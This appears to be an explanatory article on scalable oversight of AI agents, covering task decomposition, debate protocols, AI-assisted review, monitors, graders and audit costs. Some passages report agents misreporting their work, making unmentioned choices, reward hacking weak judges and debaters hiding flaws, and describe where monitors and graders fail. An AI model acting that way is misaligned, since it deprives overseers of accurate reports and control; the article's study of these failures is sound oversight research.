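A split task forms a tree. The root is the whole task, each node below it is a part, and the leaves are pieces small enough to do directly. At a leaf, the reviewer judges the piece itself. At any other node, the reviewer sees only the outputs of the parts directly below and judges whether the agent combined them properly. For the online shop, the root might be the payment system, with refunds and invoices among the nodes below it, and one leaf might be the function that rounds a refund to whole cents.

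If every node splits into two and there are 1,024 leaves, the tree has 2,047 nodes, but a path from the root to one leaf passes through only 11. At five minutes per judgment, judging every node takes about 171 hours, while judging one path takes 55 minutes. Doubling the task to 2,048 leaves doubles the first figure and adds five minutes to the second. In general, a tree with N leaves and b parts per node has

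nodes in total = (bN − 1) / (b − 1)

nodes on one path = log_b N + 1

| Parts per node | Nodes in total | Nodes on one path | Outputs to compare along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,047 | 11 | 20 |
| 4 | 1,365 | 6 | 20 |
| 32 | 1,057 | 3 | 64 |

Wider trees have fewer nodes, but each judgment covers more material.

If a single leaf is wrong, a randomly chosen path has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, so the reviewer needs guidance at every fork about which branch to check. Training is easier to supervise, because developers can label a sample of nodes from many tasks without checking any one task in full.

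### Summarizing books piece by piece

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, ran the main test of this approach with human labels. They trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. The model's input also included summaries of earlier parts of the book, to provide context from the story so far.

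People labeled individual nodes by either writing a summary themselves or choosing the better of two that the model had written. Above the lowest level, they checked the summary only against the model-written summaries it was based on, not against the book. Their choices were used to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then treated each node as a separate task, so the model got no reward for making a summary useful further up the tree.

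Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, summarizing it took 4, and comparing two summaries took 1.5. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took another hour. Together, that is over 50 times as long as one task in the tree. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time they spent on 100,000 labels would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

Most of this saving comes from sampling. A typical tree has roughly 224 nodes, so one comparison at every node would take about 15 hours at four minutes each, slightly longer than reading the book and writing a summary. People saved time by making comparisons at only a few nodes, because the model could apply what it learned there to the rest. Models trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as models trained on entire trees.

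To test the results, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a seven-point scale. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but the model's average score was well below that of the human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored much lower than the individual pieces, because mistakes accumulated from one stage of summarizing to the next. Mistakes also affected the labels, since people agreed less often about which summary was better when they were working from less coherent summaries.

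Splitting the books into parts lost some information. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that she is being asked to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A growing resentment can be central to a novel even if each sign of it is too small to include in a chapter summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

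GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, which contributed to these failures. Newer models can read a whole book without splitting it up, but the person judging the summary still needs 12 hours to read the book. Wu and colleagues suggest letting reviewers look up the original text when a summary seems confusing or contradictory. This would catch some inherited mistakes, but reviewers could miss those that seem plausible, such as a false marriage proposal.

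### What theory says about judging only short pieces

The book experiment split the text in a fixed way. An agent that plans its own work also has to choose the parts. This adds a risk, noted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), that the agents carrying out the parts will pursue a different goal from the agent that assigned them.

In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) analyzed when an agent can learn this way from people who can judge only short pieces. A high-level policy chooses up to Hₕ subgoals in turn, and low-level policies spend Hₗ steps on each, so the task has at most H = Hₕ × Hₗ steps. People can reliably judge only pieces no longer than the larger of Hₕ and Hₗ. If the payment system's 2,000 steps are split into 40 subgoals of 50 steps each, nobody has to judge more than 50 steps at once.

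The theory assumes that someone already knows how to turn each high-level choice into a definite target state, such as "refunds work for half-delivered orders", and that some policy can always reach each of those states in the allotted steps. The learned agent can be only as good as the subgoals allow. If the best payment system needs a part that nobody thought of, the guarantee is only relative to the best system without that part.

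When people give scores, they only need to score the low-level pieces. The algorithm adds up the scores within a piece and uses the total to learn which subgoals are worth choosing. It also gives a large bonus for ending in the intended state, so that an agent doesn't earn points on one piece in a way that makes the next one harder. Yan and Lipton proved that the total loss from imperfect learning is at most about the sum of the losses on the pieces. If 40 pieces each fall one point short, the whole task falls at most about 40 points short.

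That result assumes the task's value is the sum of its parts' values, so it doesn't cover tasks in which one faulty part ruins the whole. The bound it guarantees also grows with the number of distinct kinds of part, so it is most useful when the same kinds recur.

A reviewer who gives preferences may have to judge the plan as well as the parts. Someone who compares two refund pages, and then two invoice emails, has ranked ways of doing each job but hasn't shown which job matters more to the shop. Yan and Lipton proved that no number of such comparisons is guaranteed to be enough. The reviewer may also have to compare sequences of subgoals, either assuming that the agent will carry out every part perfectly or allowing for how well it currently does them.

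Assuming perfect execution is easier for the reviewer but biases the labels. With Nₗ comparisons of pieces and Nₕ comparisons of plans, the remaining error shrinks at these rates:

perfect execution: Nₗ^(−1/4) + Nₕ^(−1/2)

current execution: Nₗ^(−1/2) + Nₕ^(−1/2)

To reduce the first term tenfold, the developer needs 10,000 times as many comparisons of pieces in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. But judging current execution requires knowing how well the agent does every kind of part, and relearning this as the agent improves. If comparisons of pieces happen to cover everything that matters, the developer can skip comparing plans and still get the faster rate.

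### Following one path through the tree

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) introduced in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, builds the tree without anyone having to examine all of it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the basic step, in which a person answers a question with a model's help and the model is then trained to imitate the answer. For example, the person could split a question in two, give both halves to the model and combine its replies.

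Each round adds a level to the tree of questions. If imitation is perfect, after ten rounds a single answer from the model is equivalent to a tree with 1,024 leaves, though nobody has handled more than one question and two replies at a time. If imitation is imperfect, so that each of the 1,023 combining steps independently goes wrong 1% of the time, and any error ruins the result, the final answer is right about 0.003% of the time. Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on algorithmic problems, so their results don't show how often errors would arise in work that requires human judgment.

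In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which one AI directs the judge to the disputed part of another AI's answer. The AI defending the answer splits it into smaller claims. If the answer is wrong, at least one of those claims must be wrong too, and the opposing AI points to it. The defender then has to split that claim, and the two repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, ten such choices lead to one leaf.

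Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe how this could work for code in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The second debater says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first debater traces the function's steps and defends the result. The second disputes one call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the servers run a different version from the one documented. The judge can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

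### How few human judgments are enough?

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the number of human judgments need not grow with the length of the work. One AI debater writes out every step. A second names one step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs little more computation than the work itself, while the judge needs far less. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

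People's answers to many questions vary, so the paper also covers judgments that are partly random. Suppose the work is a review of research on caffeine and learning, and the first debater excludes a study as flawed. It has to estimate what share of people would agree, say 75%. If the second debater objects, raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to its estimate. Measuring a share near 75% to within five percentage points takes about 290 ratings.

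The number of judgments then grows in proportion to K², where K limits how far small changes in people's answers can shift the final result. If K stays constant, so does the number of judgments. But in the worst case K grows in proportion to the number of steps T, and the method saves work only if K is well below √T. The constants in the published protocol are also so large that it requires roughly 20 million judgments even with K = 1, so the theorem is useful for predicting how the number of judgments grows but not for estimating how many a real task would need.

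In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation with m elementary steps, log₂ m + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million steps. About 20 of those bits identify the disputed step, and the other three are its two inputs and its output, which the judge checks. When the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits. This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

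The 2023 protocol saves human time but requires the AI to write much more. The first debater has to explain every step in a form that a person could check, although people will check almost none of them. For the payment system, that means documenting how and why each piece of code works. The second debater then has to examine the whole explanation and predict what people would say about each step. People judge steps only during training. Once the debaters are in use, people accept the first debater's answer unless the second objects.

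### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate fails when both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can say where. This problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, arose in early experiments with debate. Suppose the first debater says that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The first debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and makes a separate claim for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the second debater can't tell which, so it will probably dispute a true one and lose.

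In prover-estimator debate, the second debater estimates the probability that each claim is true, rather than having to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, must then pick a claim whose estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a person judges the last claim. The prover's reward is larger when the estimate was further off in the direction the prover named.

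If exactly one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Most claims the prover could pick are true, so the estimate is usually off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the typical error falls to one point. A prover therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can make such estimates, on average over many questions, with computation comparable to the prover's.

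The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the 2025 paper's main theorem defined stability.

Even a stable argument may give a weak training signal. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds, which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five rounds. If payoffs are about as noisy as pass/fail verdicts, distinguishing that payoff from zero could take about 17 million debates. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so the prover has to split each claim into only a few parts.

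### When one wrong part changes the answer

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) showed in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that ρ determines the minimum amount of checking. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so checking one of the 66 at random exposes the lie about a quarter of the time, which corresponds to ρ = 4. If the debater says that only 50 studies support the claim, it is false if even one of them doesn't, and finding that one could mean checking all 50.

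In their protocol, the second debater can reject an argument that depends too much on individual parts. Otherwise it picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part. In each round, the debater picks a wrong part with probability at least 1/ρ, so a debate of d rounds exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

| Structure of the argument | Leaves | Guaranteed chance of exposing a false answer | Debates for a 95% chance |
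|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels of 99 parts, two-thirds majority at each | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| Ten levels of two parts, every part must be right | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,070 |

The guarantee in the second row is no better than the one for choosing leaves at random, and checking every leaf once would take fewer human judgments. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can beat ρᵈ by more than a constant factor if its only information about human judgment comes from asking questions. The 2023 protocol still needs only one human judgment for a tree like the one in the second row, but the AI has to examine every leaf. So when every part of an argument matters, a developer can save human time only by trusting an AI to find the error.

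Arguments that tolerate some errors don't need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) proved in *How to Avoid Debate* that if a result stays correct when a share ε of the answers are wrong, a person has to check only about 1/ε answers, though some versions of the protocol multiply this by further factors. If a false conclusion requires more than 5% of the answers to be wrong, 59 random checks find a wrong answer at least 95% of the time, whether there are a thousand answers or a million. Chen and colleagues suggest making a result more tolerant of errors by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which multiplies the number of judgments the result depends on.

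### Experiments with debate

Recent experiments suggest that debate often helps judges who know less than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge labeled a stronger model's answers more accurately after debate than after seeing the answer alone or hearing from a single adviser. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, which was not itself trained, to train a stronger model. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes less when training used debate.

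*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) presented debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries to two kinds of judge, people and weaker language models. Only the people corrected their judgments. Experiments that use an AI judge in place of a person could therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

Debate also works better if it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models have an advantage when they argue for what they believe, which favors the truth only when those beliefs are correct.

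*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system widens. It used four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and wargames. At a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

These experiments mainly test whether judges reach the right answer. The theory's main claim about long tasks is that the judge's work grows only with the logarithm of the task's size. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed whether this holds for debates between real language models as an open question.

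### When every part passes and the whole fails

Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify that correct answers to the parts settle the whole question. In software, this is often the hardest thing to verify. Suppose two modules of the shop's payment system each pass review:

- The order module sends a payment request and sends it again if there is no reply within 10 seconds. Its reviewer confirms that it resends lost requests.
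- The payment module charges the customer's card once for each request and replies when the bank confirms. Its reviewer confirms that one request never produces two charges.

One day the bank takes 15 seconds to confirm. The order module sends a second request after 10 seconds and the customer pays twice, even though each module does what its reviewer was told it should do.

A reviewer at the node above could notice the problem only if the modules' descriptions include both the 10-second limit and the bank's delays. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, only the reviewer at the root sees parts from opposite halves together, after nine rounds of summarizing. If each round keeps a given detail 90% of the time, that reviewer has about a 15% chance of seeing both details. Wu and colleagues' summaries lost details of this kind between chapters.

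One remedy is to check the interfaces, the rules for how parts communicate. The shop could require every payment request to include an order number and the payment module to charge for each order only once. A program can enforce both rules. If each of 20 modules communicates with three others, there are 30 interfaces, and reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes ten hours. Reviewing all 190 possible pairs would take 63 hours. The shorter review misses indirect effects, such as one module slowing down a database that another uses.

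Integration tests run the parts together and can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but only under the conditions tested. Ten conditions that can each be on or off, such as a slow bank or a half-delivered order, have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have about a million. Six well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings for ten conditions. They would catch the double charge if it requires only a slow bank and automatic resending, but could miss a fault that requires three conditions at once.

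People can also judge the plan before the agent builds anything. A reviewer who asks which module ensures that each order is charged only once would find that neither does. There is little to read, because a plan for 20 modules may fit on a few pages, but the reviewer must understand payments well enough to ask the question. The reviewer is also judging the plan as if every module will work perfectly, which Yan and Lipton found to be easier but biased.

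Suppose each of the 20 modules takes two hours to review, the interfaces take ten hours, the plan takes three and writing the integration tests takes 20. The total is 73 hours, compared with 80 for a person to build the system and 200 for three reviewers to check every step. In training, the 33 hours for the plan, interfaces and tests are spent only once if every attempt follows the same plan. The 40 hours of module reviews recur with every attempt unless developers review only a sample of the modules.

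## How much can AI assistance lower the cost of each judgment?

Even after an agent had split the shop's payment system into modules, people would need about 73 hours to check it. AI can reduce that time by pointing reviewers to likely faults or by making some of the judgments itself. In experiments so far, AI help has reduced the number of human judgments more than the time each one takes, and reviewers have often copied the AI's mistakes.

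### Better judgments per hour

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that expense is a more central problem than the one researchers often describe, in which an AI does something too subtle for people to judge. People could eventually judge most individual actions, but an AI takes so many that investigating each one is too expensive. If the shop has 100 hours of review a month and its agent takes 10,000 actions, each action gets an average of 36 seconds. AI help is then worthwhile if it lets reviewers make better judgments in the same time.

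Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. Reviewers would probably catch a dangerous action by such a system if they could spend the whole project's budget on it, but they could easily miss it if they had only 36 seconds. They may also judge an action well but too late to stop it.

The contrary view is that humans cannot judge some work, however much they spend. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. It proposes testing methods on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. Shlegeris accepts that the two views agree for very subtle actions, since a check that costs more than the whole project is effectively impossible. *Quick thoughts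 on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that all available human labor will be too little for robust alignment. It adds that relying on AI assistance is circular, because people would need a trustworthy AI to help them check whether AI is trustworthy.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* reports that oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10% in code auditing, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics. The overseers were AI models weaker than the ones they oversaw, so the figures don't show what people could do with more time.

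### What each kind of help saves

| Help | What the reviewer still has to do | What it can save |
|---|---|---|
| Critique of the work | Check each alleged fault | Time spent searching for faults |
| Summary linked to evidence | Read the linked passages and look for omissions | Time spent reading the record |
| Answers from the agent | Check whether the answers are true | Time spent reconstructing what happened |
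| Automated grader | Judge doubtful cases and a random sample | Most of the judgments |

Critiques save the most time when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. But if a critique lists 20 alleged faults that take three minutes each to check, the reviewer spends an hour on it even if only two are real. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents complained that the reviews focused on minor issues, were too long and could mislead human reviewers. Interactive tools may work better. In *ExCritique* (2026), people looking for problems in AI-written explanations found more of them with a visual tool than with a simpler one in the same short session.

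Questioning the AI is a flexible form of help, but the reviewer has to know what to ask. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that more structured assistance did no better than simply consulting an AI model, even though participants in one of the studies could check the model's statements online.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed in *Human-AI Complementarity* how an automated grader can spare people most of the judgments. Their AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind rated 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. People rated only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less.

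| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People only, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People judged 85% fewer sentences. They probably saved less time than that, around 75%, because they rated about 25 sentences an hour in the full set but only 15 an hour when judging doubtful ones with evidence.

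The best help showed raters search results and quotations but not the AI's opinion. This evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made raters less accurate when it was wrong. In a later round, evidence no longer helped the more experienced raters, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate.

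Gains were smaller in later experiments on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) sent doubtful cases to people, which raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and those items were hard to identify from the AI's confidence.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe agent plans and deceptive answers. Groups of three people working without help were right on 36.7% of the items that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong. When people had three candidate answers from Sonnet to choose from, this fell to 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people also agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right. The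 comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that AI assistance can remove the human corrections that make oversight valuable.

These results are consistent with a meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

### Reviewing a computer-using agent

Most of those items were much shorter than an agent's record of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

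In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once using the standard display of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

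The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished run:

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Average time for all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text linked to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a sensible plan easy to see but can hide a mistake in carrying it out.

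The third study tested a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the full record. Each participant judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
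| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People identified wrong answers 15% faster, but the time saved across all answers was only 5%. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two fewer correct answers. They were also more confident than before about the errors they missed.

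The study had 12 participants, so its estimates are imprecise, and the data are also compatible with no time saved. The researchers wrote the new display's notes by hand, whereas a real system would need an AI to write them. The notes also followed the agent's own account, so the display showed a green check mark if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. This may have contributed to the false confidence.

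In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a coding agent. The participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent defects, which passed the study's hidden checks, and still felt sure of their judgment. This suggests that AI assistance should, where it can, produce a visible failure, such as a test that charges a card twice, rather than a tidier description of the agent's work.

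### Choices the agent did not mention

A reviewer also needs to know which of an agent's many choices deserve attention. In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduced AgentMonBench, which tests whether AI monitors can find important choices that a software agent did not raise with the user. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- SpecGAP removes requirements from a project's documentation. The monitor has to find important behavior in the code that the documentation no longer covers.
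- SilentSwap changes five documented behaviors in each project without causing any existing test to fail. The monitor has to find the changes.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions and stops each one just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it.

Eight models served as monitors, working either from the original material or from a graph in which a program had grouped related pieces of evidence, such as a request, the agent's actions and its reply. The table gives their lowest and highest scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

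| Test | Input | Identifying the choice | Locating the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Original | 0.12–0.49 | 0.17–0.50 |
| | Graph | 0.22–0.56 | 0.36–0.60 |
| SilentSwap | Original | 0.13–0.69 | 0.26–0.56 |
| | Graph | 0.16–0.73 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Original | 0.26–0.51 | 0.34–0.55 |
| | Graph | 0.28–0.52 | 0.37–0.61 |

The evidence score for FeedbackTrace is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence. The best monitors scored only 61%. Without the graph, three of the monitors averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions but 42% on the longest third, where the typical record had about 86,000 tokens. With the graph, they averaged 53% on the longest third.

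In these tests the monitors knew that there was something to find. A separate test mixed 50 sessions that contained a choice worth reporting with 50 that did not:

| Monitor | Input | Sessions correctly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% |
| | Graph | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% |
| | Graph | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% |
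| | Graph | 54% | 16% |

Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 coding sessions contain such a choice and a person needs ten minutes to review a session. Reviewing everything takes 167 hours, or 200 minutes per choice found. GLM-5.3 with the graph would flag 27 of the 50 sessions and 152 others. Reviewing those 179 sessions takes 30 hours, or 66 minutes per choice found, but misses 23 choices. GPT-5.6 Luna without the graph would flag 881 sessions and save almost no review time. A mediocre monitor can therefore help reviewers find more choices in a fixed number of hours, but it can't replace full review when every missed choice matters.

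### Graders and long trajectories

An automated grader saves more human time on longer work, but its verdicts tend to become less reliable. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three AI judges of web agents. The judges recognized 84–88% of successful attempts on the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18–48% on the longest third. Two of the judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old. The analysis also does not show that length alone caused the drop.

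More recent tests show a similar pattern. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), graders' accuracy was fairly stable for trajectories below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Some graders overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long run of helpful actions. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method for finding the step that caused a failure. The method found the exact step in 45.8% of trajectories with 11–32 steps but only 17.2% of those with 33–130 steps, and still did better than the alternatives. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that on long trajectories, graders lose more accuracy at locating the first error than at judging individual steps, and that the strongest models generally lose less accuracy.

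A grader's accuracy also depends on what it sees. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated customer-support agent. A grader that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of the runs with hidden faults, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the corresponding clean runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every hidden fault and none of 100 clean runs. The support desk had exact rules, which made its steps unusually easy to check.

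Developers therefore can't assume that a grader's accuracy on short tasks holds on long ones. Suppose a grader recognizes 85% of successes on short tasks and 35% on long ones, and never passes a failure. If an agent succeeds on half of its long tasks, the grader passes 17.5% of all the long tasks. Dividing by the short-task figure to correct for missed successes gives an estimated success rate of 17.5% / 0.85, or about 21%, when the true rate is 50%.

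### How many audits does a grader need?

People can measure a grader's errors by judging a random sample of its cases themselves. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, they need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

audits. The formula assumes that the auditors are right.

| Error rate | Margin | Audits needed | At 10 minutes each | At 16 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
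| 50% | ±5 points | 385 | 64 hours | 3 working years |
| 10% | ±5 points | 139 | 23 hours | 1 working year |
| 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,522 | 254 hours | 12 working years |
| 0.1% | ±0.05 points | 15,352 | 2,559 hours | 123 working years |

The number of audits needed to check an AI grader hardly depends on how many cases it grades, so auditing costs little per case when there are millions of short ones. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in several languages, compared three AI judges with human labels on 400 items, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points. All three judges and the human labels produced the same ranking of the agents.

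Rare errors take many audits to detect because most audits find nothing. If one approved run in 1,000 exposes customers' card numbers, 385 random audits have a 68% chance of missing every such run. If n audits find no serious errors, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 clean audits to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. At 16 hours each, 3,000 audits would take 24 working years.

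Measuring how many faults a grader misses is harder still, because only faulty runs provide information. Estimating the miss rate to within ten percentage points takes up to about 97 faulty runs. If 1% of runs are faulty, auditors would have to judge about 9,700 random runs to find that many. Developers can insert faults instead, as Mohammadi did, but artificial faults may be easier for the grader to detect than real ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that an agent's reported quality should account for the miss rate. If a grader catches one defect in five and reports defects in 2% of runs, the true rate is about 10%.

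Auditors can save time by checking a larger share of some groups of cases than others, provided every case has a known chance of selection. Suppose a grader approves 900 runs and rejects 100. Auditors check a random 10% of the approvals and find nine that should have failed, which suggests about 90 among all 900. They check a random half of the rejections and find 20 that should have passed, which suggests about 40 among all 100. The estimated number of successes is 900 − 90 + 40 = 850, and estimating it takes 140 audits instead of 1,000.

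Ameur and colleagues tested a refined version of this method in simulations. Randomly auditing 12% of cases gave an average error of about 2 percentage points in an agent's estimated success rate. Reusing error rates measured on 4,800 earlier labels gave an average error of 7.7 points, because those labels didn't cover all the kinds of trajectory the agents produced. Ameur and colleagues also warn against checking the results after every case and stopping when they look decisive. In one simulation, ordinary 95% confidence intervals stayed correct throughout such monitoring only 53.5% of the time. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so 99.5% of the time, but were wider.

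People may need instructions to audit this way. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants overseeing an AI that graded students' tests initially tended to regrade every test. They later found it more achievable to check a subset, such as borderline or extreme grades. Checking suspicious cases can find errors, but reviewers can estimate how many remain among the cases that look fine only by checking a random sample of those too.

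### When the grader and the agent share blind spots

A second AI grader adds less protection than it seems to if both graders make the same mistakes. If each misses a share m of faults and the correlation between their misses is φ, both miss

m² + φ m(1 − m)

of them. With m at 10% and independent misses, only 1% of faults get past both. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. At that correlation, 6.4% get past both. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, which would leave 4.7%. A person therefore provides a more independent check than a second model, though still far from a fully independent one.

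The three judges in *WorldBench* agreed on 94.1% of items, but they would also agree if they made the same mistakes. Ameur and colleagues showed that it is impossible to tell from the judges' verdicts alone how dependent their errors are, so developers need outside evidence such as human labels. Taking the majority of repeated answers from one grader can lower accuracy. If the grader is right only 40% of the time on a certain kind of long trajectory, a majority of three independent answers is right 35% of the time.

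The danger is greater when the grader resembles the agent it judges. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes while building the payment system and fixes the 80 it recognizes before submitting its work. A grader based on the same model might catch 80% of a random set of mistakes but none of the 20 that remain. Training on the grader's verdicts would then reward work that contains those mistakes.

Human audits can expose a shared blind spot only if the auditors don't pick it up from their AI assistant. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice, or showing them evidence without a verdict. The first option loses much of the time the assistant could have saved. For the payment system, each independent audit would still take the full 16 hours.

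## How much human attention do agents need when they work for days?

Audits measure how often finished work is wrong, but someone also has to decide when to check an agent that is still running. Companies that run many agents have little time for this. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

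That ratio limits how closely people can supervise. For each person's eight-hour day, agents run for 24.8 hours, which leaves

480 minutes / 24.8 agent-hours ≈ 19 minutes per agent-hour

This is a ceiling, because it assumes that people do nothing else. A researcher who spends a quarter of the day supervising has about five minutes per agent-hour. The ceiling is lower for the heaviest users. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), by June employees at the 99th percentile regularly ran agents for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day, which leaves at most eight minutes of attention per agent-hour.

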